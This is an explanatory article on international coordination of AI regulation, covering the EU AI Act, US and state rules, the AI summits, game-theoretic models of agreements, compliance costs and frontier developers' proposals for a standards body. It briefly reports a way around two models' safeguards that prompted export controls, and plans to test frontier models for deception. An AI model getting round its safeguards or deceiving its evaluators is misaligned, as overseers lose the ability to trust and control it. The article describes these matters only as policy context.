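# Calls for a common global approach to AI regulation, and what international coordination can do about AI risks

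## Background: rules, standards, assurance and the AI summits

International coordination of AI regulation is the attempt by governments, companies and standards bodies to make different countries' rules for artificial intelligence (AI) more consistent, and to deal jointly with risks that no country can contain alone. Companies and trade bodies mostly ask for laws, technical standards and checks that are consistent across countries. Many governments and researchers care more about the shared risks, which countries and AI developers have discussed at a series of international summits since 2023. People often argue for both aims in the same words, but whether consistent rules are worthwhile and achievable is a separate question from whether agreement between countries makes AI safer.

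### What a law, a standard and a check each do

Suppose a company makes hiring software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and sells it to employers in Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

A law sets out what the company must achieve and gives a public authority the power to act if the company fails. The main example is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk". *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among them, along with biometrics, education, migration and access to essential services. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. These duties are general. For instance, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy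 but sets no figure for a hiring tool.

A standard supplies the missing detail. It is a technical or management specification that committees of engineers, companies and officials write and agree on in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A standard for hiring tools might specify which groups of applicants to compare, how many applications to test and what to record. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb with a similar level of detail in 1978. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it falls below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold, and the tool's maker would be expected to explain the difference.

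Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but EU law gives companies a strong reason to follow European ones. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted as a way to meet a legal requirement, it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it has met that requirement unless there is evidence to the contrary.

AI assurance means measuring, testing, auditing or certifying an AI system or its maker so that others can rely on the result. A conformity assessment is a check that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard or legal requirement. Either the maker or an outside body can carry it out, and the choice varies from place to place even for the same product. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use AI hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. In the EU,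 the maker of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk systems that involve outside assessors.

### Harmonisation, interoperability and mutual recognition

Suppose the company now keeps four compliance files, one for each market. Governments could reduce that work in several ways, which differ in how much each country has to give up.

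Harmonisation means making the rules of different countries the same, so that a company would keep one compliance file for all of them. The AI Act does this for the EU's 27 member states, so a tool that meets the German requirements meets the Spanish ones too. In exchange, no member state can set its own requirements on matters the Act covers.

Interoperability leaves the rules different but lets work done to meet one count towards another. The company would keep one main file and add a short supplement for each market. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to "promote interoperability with existing compliance regimes". The EU has begun to do something similar within its own law. Where EU product legislation already gives protection equivalent to a requirement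 of the AI Act, the amending regulation lets the Commission limit that requirement, so that a manufacturer does not have to prove the same thing twice.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts tests or certificates issued in another, even if their requirements differ. For example, a laboratory in Munich might test a product against British requirements, and the British authorities would accept the result. The company would not need a separate test in Britain, but its product would still have to meet both sets of requirements. This may help the maker of the hiring tool very little in Europe, since EU law does not require it to get an outside certificate. A company that makes face-recognition software and needs an outside assessor would gain more.

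### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Most of its high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the hiring tool, are delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices are delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

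The legislators explained in the preamble that the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late, and concluded that starting on time would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the date. The delay is relevant to every later proposal for common rules. The EU had a single legal text, a common court and a budget, but still could not apply the text on schedule because companies had no agreed way to show that they complied.

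Some products may also remain exempt after the delay ends. If the company puts its hiring tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, the high-risk duties do not apply to the tool. Tools meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Companies whose systems for generating text, images, audio or video were already on the market had until 2 December to mark the output as artificial. A new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent also took effect on 2 December. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

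The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. President Trump set the federal position on advanced models on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

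Tanner and colleagues point to a gap in the design. The order does not directly mention testing, and it puts the Treasury and the security agencies in the lead, with only a consulting role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Yet that institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US version of an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks). The center has its own agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether these would connect with the arrangements under the order.

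The US administration took further steps on AI in the following months but did not turn to regulation. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September it presented another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. On that occasion the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

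None of this affects the hiring tool much. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for leaving out lending, hiring and health care, where researchers have documented unequal treatment by algorithms. In those fields the AI-specific rules come from the states, and they change quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The replacement covers automated decision-making and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state issued an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October, less than three months before that date. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and objected that the state had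 offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The start of enforcement is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that it was on hold after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier act.

An Illinois law on AI in employment has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. Since 1 October, employers in Connecticut who give official notice of large layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part, Mills wrote. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

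Federal politicians have tried more than once to override this patchwork of state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. In July the administration put forward a proposal against state AI laws that named Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed every federal move of this kind since December 2025. It argues that neither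 a president nor an agency can erase state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November. The November elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive that change, but thinks a federal standard has become possible. For now, companies that want globally consistent AI rules still face different rules across US states.

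China has introduced separate regulations for recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI services offered to the public (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). Providers of services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The hiring tool falls mainly under the 2021 law on personal information, which requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and lets people refuse a fully automated decision that has a major effect on them.

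The United Kingdom chose in 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators, and at the end of 2025 it still had no general AI act. The hiring tool's British customers must follow equality and data protection law. Data protection law lets applicants contest a significant automated decision and ask for a human to review it. The EU, Britain, China and Colorado all call for human involvement, but the documents that would prove it differ in each.

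### The summit series

The summits grew out of concern about frontier AI and had little to do with uses such as hiring tools. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that it had three aims: to strengthen the science of frontier risks, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety policies, and to build towards cooperation on dangers that cross borders. The first aim led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by an expert panel. The second led companies to promise at the Seoul summit that they would publish frontier safety frameworks, setting out which dangerous capabilities each developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

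These promises and the declarations that governments have signed are voluntary commitments, which no court or agency can enforce. No summit has produced a binding agreement, which would create legal duties for the states that join it. The table's figures for Paris and New Delhi come from Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads*.

| Date | Host | Theme | Main document | Who signed or refused |
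|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU signed, including the US and China |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK (Seoul) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration; a longer ministerial statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 10 countries and the EU signed the declaration, 27 and the EU the statement; China signed neither; 16 companies made the commitments |
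| February 2025 | France (Paris) | "AI Action": investment, public benefit, sustainability | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries signed, including China and India; the US and the UK refused |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | "AI for All": development and access | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 86 countries signed, including the US and China |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | To come | To come |
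| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | To come | To come | To come |

The summits changed direction in Paris, where the French hosts widened the agenda to include investment and economic opportunity. RUSI's commentator recalls that participants who wanted to present work on security threats and company safety frameworks had to organise their own sessions in hotels around the city. The British government said it refused to sign the summit statement because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not cover national security in enough depth.

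The American refusal is harder to explain. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity was partly to blame. Nawar thinks Washington believed the Paris text could lead to supranational constraints and the New Delhi text could not. That fits the general American position, but neither text was binding, so their legal form cannot explain the difference. Content and political mood probably mattered as well. The increase from 58 signatures to 86 is poor evidence of growing agreement on risk, because the subject had shifted towards development and access by the later statement.

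President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit, and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit, prosperity through AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which brings safety back into the official wording. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society will be consulted at a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the government's delegate for the summit. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out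 strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The minister Albert Rösti has said that Switzerland wants developing countries to take part and wants AI governance to work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

### Two kinds of agreement

Whether a voluntary declaration can be enough depends on what the countries are trying to agree about. In *Coordination and Collaboration: Regimes in an Anarchic World* (1982), the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished between two kinds of international arrangements. Some help states coordinate, which means avoiding an outcome they all dislike, such as a clash of incompatible systems. Others help them collaborate, which means reaching an outcome they all want but each has a reason to undermine.

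Small payoff tables show the difference. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first. In each cell, the first number is Country 1's payoff and the second is Country 2's.

In the first table, the countries choose a technical standard, such as one for documenting hiring tools. Country 1's companies already use standard A, and Country 2's already use standard B.

| | Country 2 uses A | Country 2 uses B |
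|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both countries do badly if their standards differ, but each would prefer the shared standard to be its own, so they may haggle for years. Suppose they settle on A. If Country 1 then switched to B by itself, its payoff would fall from 3 to 0. If Country 2 switched by itself, its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Even Country 2, which wanted B, has no reason to leave, so the agreement holds without inspectors or penalties. This is a coordination problem, in which all gain from making the same choice and nobody gains by departing from it afterwards.

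In the second table, the countries decide whether to require their AI developers to accept the burdens of safety, such as delaying a powerful model until they have tested it thoroughly. A country that does not require this counts as racing.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

When both countries are careful, each gets 3. If Country 1 secretly begins to race, it gets 4. If Country 2 is already racing, Country 1 gets 1 by staying careful and 2 by racing. Country 1 therefore does better by racing whatever Country 2 does, and the same reasoning applies to Country 2. Both end up racing and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by staying careful. This is a collaboration problem, in which all gain if all show restraint, but each gains more by breaking the deal while others keep it, and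 signing the deal does not change these payoffs.

Repetition can change these incentives. Suppose the countries face this choice every year, and each will respond to a breach by racing from then on. A country that cheats gains 1 point in the year of the breach and loses 1 point in every later year, because it gets 2 points instead of 3. The deal holds if each country values a point next year at least half as much as a point today. This assumes that the other side notices the breach within the year. If a breach stays hidden for two years, the cheating country collects the extra point twice, and the required value rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If nobody ever notices, the deal fails however much the countries value future points. Such a deal therefore needs verification, the means by which the parties check that the others keep an agreement.

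Much of the argument over international AI policy is in effect a dispute about the numbers in the second table. A government that believed an untested model would endanger its own population might put the value of racing alone at 2.5, below the 3 for shared care. If both sides held that view, neither would want to break an agreement to be careful, provided it trusted the other to keep to it. A government that expected a decisive military or economic lead would put the figure well above 4, and an agreement would then need stricter checks.

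A single agreement can also involve both problems. Countries that pick a common test for hiring tools have solved a coordination problem. If one of them then lets its assessors pass weak products to attract companies, the rest face a collaboration problem, and a certificate from that country is less reliable than its wording suggests.

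## The business case for consistent rules, and what divergent rules cost

Business groups treat the differences between national AI rules mainly as a coordination problem. They argue that companies, their customers and governments would all gain from common requirements. Trade bodies have argued this since 2023 on behalf of companies that sell or use AI, such as the maker of the hiring tool. In 2026, frontier AI developers also argued for common tests of the most powerful models.

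### The argument

The first argument for consistent rules is that divergent ones make companies duplicate work. A company that sells a hiring tool in several countries must find out what each country requires, test the tool and document the results. If four regulators want proof of human oversight in different forms, the company has to describe the same procedure four times. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents more than 45 million companies in over 170 countries, makes this argument about technical requirements. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025) links separate national requirements to higher compliance costs for businesses of all sizes and slower adoption of AI.

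Companies may also be unsure which rules apply to them. The International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG), a joint venture between the City of London Corporation and the finance lobby TheCityUK, wrote to the British government before the Bletchley summit in 2023. IRSG's *Coherent and interoperable international regulatory framework on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* attributes much of the friction to countries defining AI differently and applying their laws to different things. The same problem can arise inside one country. *Regulating AI*, an early 2023 paper from the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), gives the example of a financial firm that has to consider the data protection regulator's framework for auditing AI, pending changes to data protection law and guidance from the financial regulator. Such a firm, it says, has no clear direction on which takes precedence.

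Uncertainty about the rules can delay AI adoption. Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, a British body with about 20,000 members, described boards that must approve AI strategies without knowing who is liable if a system causes harm. "Businesses don't fear regulation. They fear uncertainty," she said, as quoted in Computing's *Business and policy leaders join peers in renewed call for cross-industry AI*. But Young was supporting a new British AI law, not international alignment. Such a law would give British directors clearer rules, but it would also give foreign suppliers one more set to comply with, which can add to the duplication that exporters complain about.

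Both problems affect small firms more than large ones, because the cost of understanding a law depends little on a company's size. Young expects large firms to use their legal budgets to manage the uncertainty and smaller ones to suffer disproportionately. The ICC argues that international standards would reduce this burden by giving small firms one way to satisfy both customers and regulators.

Divergent rules also make it harder for buyers to compare products. One hiring tool may come with a New York bias audit, which reports selection rates for different groups, and another with a European declaration that it meets the AI Act. An employer can't tell from these documents which tool treats applicants more fairly. If both makers had to run the same test on comparable data and publish the results, the employer could compare the tools.

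The CBI extended the argument from companies to the whole British economy, warning that parallel AI regimes could keep foreign products out of the UK and leave British businesses with more expensive or worse ones. It said they could also shut growing British companies out of export markets and discourage multinationals from developing AI in the UK. It did not estimate how likely or how large these effects would be.

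### What the trade bodies ask for

Trade bodies tend to use words such as "coherent", "aligned" and "interoperable" for three requests that would have quite different effects: identical laws, mutual recognition of tests and certificates, and shared standards.

Hardly anyone asks for identical laws. The accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY came closest in July 2023, when they advised the British government to seek "as much harmonisation as possible" between regimes, but they presented harmonisation as a way to support interoperability and reduce costs, complexity and risk. They also urged the government to draw on accountants' skill in assessing risks and controls, which would bring their profession work in AI assurance.

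The IRSG made a more modest request for shared definitions and a common baseline of principles, on which countries could build different but compatible regimes. It accepted that legal traditions and ethical values shape national rules, and it warned the UK against a "unique, insular regime". In 2025, the Business 7, which brings together business federations from the G7 countries, made a similar request for interoperable regulation and aligned technical standards in *Digital Regulatory Interoperability*.

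The ICC mainly asks governments to use shared international standards. It wants them to cite these standards in legislation, to consider accepting conformity with a standard as sufficient proof that a company meets a legal requirement, and to use the same standards when they buy AI systems. It objects to the European Commission's decision to order separate European standards for the AI Act, because these may differ slightly from the international ones. It mentions mutual recognition only once, as one of several useful efforts.

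| Group | Identical laws | Mutual recognition | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA and EY, 2023 | As close as possible | No specific request | No specific request |
| CBI, 2023 | No | No specific request | Yes, if they stay voluntary |
| IRSG, 2023 | No, a common baseline | No specific request | Yes |
| ICC, 2025 | No | Brief mention | Main request |
| B7, 2025 | No, interoperable rules | No specific request | Yes |

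The ICC and the CBI disagree about how much force standards should have. The CBI opposed mandatory standards because they could freeze development while the technology was still changing. The ICC's proposal would give standards much the same force as they have under the EU's presumption of conformity, which few companies would risk going without.

A shared standard also leaves some differences between laws. For example, two countries could use the same test for hiring tools, but one might require a selection ratio of at least 0.8 and the other 0.9. A company would need to test its tool only once, but a tool that scored 0.85 would be legal in one country and not in the other. Standards mainly save companies the work of measuring and documenting the same thing in different ways. Governments still have to agree on how much risk to accept if they want the same product to be legal everywhere.

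### What reusable work would save

A simple formula shows how the savings arise. Let F be the cost of complying with one country's rules and n the number of countries in which the company sells. Let s be the share of the work that it can reuse in each further country. The company pays F in the first country and (1 − s)F in each of the other n − 1, so the total is:

F + (n − 1)(1 − s)F = F(1 + (n − 1)(1 − s))

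The figures in the table are invented and assume five countries and an F of €200,000. The last two columns show the total as a share of yearly revenue for a small firm and a large firm.

| Share of work reused (s) | Total cost | Firm with €2 million in revenue | Firm with €200 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1,000,000 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | €600,000 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | €360,000 | 18% | 0.18% |
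| 1 | €200,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

If rules differ but are compatible enough for companies to reuse 80% of their compliance work, companies get 80% of the saving that identical laws would bring. This helps to explain why trade bodies ask for interoperability, which can bring most of the benefit without any parliament having to adopt another country's law.

In practice, a small firm would stay out of most of the markets rather than spend half its revenue on compliance. If it keeps €25 of every €100 in sales after its other costs, it needs €800,000 of sales in a new country to cover a compliance cost of €200,000. If it can reuse 80% of its earlier compliance work, the cost falls to €40,000 and it needs only €160,000 of sales. For small firms, the cost of divergent rules is therefore largely lost sales, which a survey of compliance spending would miss.

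Common rules reduce the burden on small firms but don't remove their disadvantage. In every row of the table, the small firm's burden is 100 times the large firm's because both pay the same amount. To narrow that gap, governments would have to lower F for small firms, for example through simpler paperwork or exemptions.

The formula also assumes that a common rule costs no more than a national one. If countries agreed on a stricter rule that cost €300,000, the firm in five countries would still save money compared with the €360,000 it pays when it can reuse 80% of its work, but a firm that sells only at home would pay €100,000 more and gain nothing. The formula also leaves out contradictory rules, which may force a company to build two versions of a product. It treats compliance as a one-time expense, although rules change. A company that had prepared for Colorado's 2024 act would have lost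 some of that work when the state replaced the act.

### Estimates of the real costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs concern the EU's AI Act. The European Commission paid for the main one, the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), by Renda and colleagues at the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They estimated the staff time each requirement would take and multiplied it by wage rates. On this basis, the Commission expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking conformity could cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

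A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) would pay much more. Renda and colleagues estimate that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The invented figure of €200,000 is near the bottom of that range.

Mueller drew a more alarming conclusion from the same study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He calculated that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, which would cut profits by 40% at a firm with €10 million in turnover, and that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. His publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, belongs to a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. Laurer, Renda and Yeung of CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's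 AI Act* (2021) that the highest figures applied only to firms that had none of the required practices in place.

Much of this dispute therefore depends on what companies already do. A maker of medical devices could extend its existing quality management system to AI, while a start-up may not have one. Both estimates also have two weaknesses as evidence for common rules. They are based on the Commission's 2021 draft, which the Parliament and Council later changed, and they measure the cost of only one law, so they do not show how much of the work a company could reuse in Britain or Colorado.

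The appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, questioned 113 European AI start-ups about the EU's draft AI Act for its *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). A third expected the law to class their systems as high-risk, against the 5 to 15% that the Commission had assumed. Half thought the act would slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. The sample does not represent all start-ups, and firms worried about the law had more reason to answer. Because the survey recorded expectations about a draft, it cannot show how many firms later left.

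The B7 gives a broader figure, that 44% of European businesses cite regulation as the primary barrier to adopting AI. It provides no source, sample or question wording, so the figure is weak evidence. The figure also covers regulation in general, so it may include businesses that would object to the AI Act even if every other country adopted the same rules.

*Regulatory Divergence* (2018) reports a survey of more than 250 compliance and regulatory leaders at financial institutions. Its sponsors were the International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, a lobby group separate from the OECD. Respondents typically estimated the cost of divergent regulation at 5 to 10% of annual turnover, and the sponsors estimated a total of $780 billion a year. Both sponsors represent members who want more consistent rules. Finance also has far older and denser regulation than AI, so these percentages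 do not apply to AI.

Trade economists have less of a stake in the answer and work with observed trade flows. Nordås (2016), in the OECD's *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI)*, compared the services rules of about 40 countries and scored how much each pair differed on a scale from 0 to 1. After allowing for how restrictive the rules were, she found that a score 0.05 lower was associated with about 2.5% more services exports. This supports the claim that divergence itself has a cost, apart from how strict the rules are. But the rules covered matters such as foreign ownership and professional licences, and countries that trade heavily with each other may align their rules because of the trade.

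The closest work on digital rules is *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, which governments fund. It models the global economic effects of different rules for sending data across borders. In its model, global output would fall by roughly 5% if every country closed its borders to data, and by more than 1% if countries split into rival blocs. Output would rise by almost 2% if all countries kept data flows open with safeguards. It would fall by about 1% if countries abolished their data rules altogether, because people and firms would trust foreign services less.

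That last result matters for AI because it means that having no rules anywhere, though consistent, would not be the cheapest option. The OECD and WTO figures come from simulations that depend on assumptions about trust, and data rules are only part of what an AI company has to follow. Together with Nordås's results, these figures make it likely that large differences between AI rules reduce trade. Nobody can yet convert them into a figure for what divergent AI laws cost, and most of the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started to apply.

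### The developers' proposals at Évian

The leading AI developers made their case to heads of government on 17 June 2026, at a G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among 11 chief executives at a working lunch that lasted more than two hours, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Five days earlier, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching both off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

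Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, took this as a plea against divergent national rules. Axios' *New global order* (2026) instead describes it as an appeal to democracies to stay together against authoritarian governments. Amodei's other requests fit that reading better. The Next Web, citing a person with knowledge of the talks, reported that he wanted cooperation on access to frontier models and a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. He also wanted countries to work together on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. His remark about splintering is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic asked for uniform regulation.

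Altman's request was closer to the usual business case. He called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. He also told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

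The trade bodies had asked for common rules so that companies could sell in more countries. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented common standards as a way for countries to keep their access to American models. He told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). A government that had just seen Washington cut off access to two of those models had a strong reason to agree, regardless of its view of the standards.

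Other participants were sympathetic. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, an OpenAI official said in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British video company Synthesia, told POLITICO that standards were the most realistic thing to agree on.

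The summit produced no binding commitments. The leaders agreed to share data and to pursue impartial evaluations and common standards for assessment methods, according to the G7 Research Group. They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. President Emmanuel Macron announced a platform for a group of democracies to define standards, and a ministerial meeting in September to shape it.

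The three developers soon proposed different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Altman wanted a US-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision. All three would limit the rules to a small class of frontier models, so none of the plans would help the maker of the hiring tool.

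### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's plan went furthest, proposing a testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Formal rules could follow once the tests proved reliable, according to Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Industry would provide most of the money, but independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board, Fortune (2026) reported. Hassabis also thought a system started in the United States could become the basis for international standards, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier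 AI Models*.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

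Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal supervision. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly questioned new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

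The planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the resources for increasingly complex tests, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work, 李 wrote.

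The new authority lacks the legal backing that FINRA has. US law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. By contrast, companies could decline to join the new authority or leave it. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers.

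This gap matters more for some of the authority's tasks than for others. Agreeing on a common format for incident reports is a coordination problem, and companies that adopt the format have little reason to abandon it. Holding back a finished model for 30 days is a collaboration problem, because a competitor outside the scheme can release its own model in the meantime. FINRA can impose costly duties because its members cannot escape them by leaving. A voluntary authority would have to rely on customers, insurers or governments to penalise companies that stayed outside.

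In late September the authority was still a plan, with no chief executive or settled membership rules. Meanwhile, the EU and 21 countries asked on 22 September for international supervision of frontier AI, and the next day Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, Stan reported.

### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law limits what companies can agree among themselves, even to improve safety. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

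US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements alone do not normally prove one. A standards body with members, votes and written rules would clearly involve an agreement, so the dispute would be about whether its rules were reasonable.

US courts generally tolerate joint safety standards, but not if companies use the process to exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times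 reported. If the new authority wrote tests that only its founders could afford, Gomez would also have an antitrust argument.

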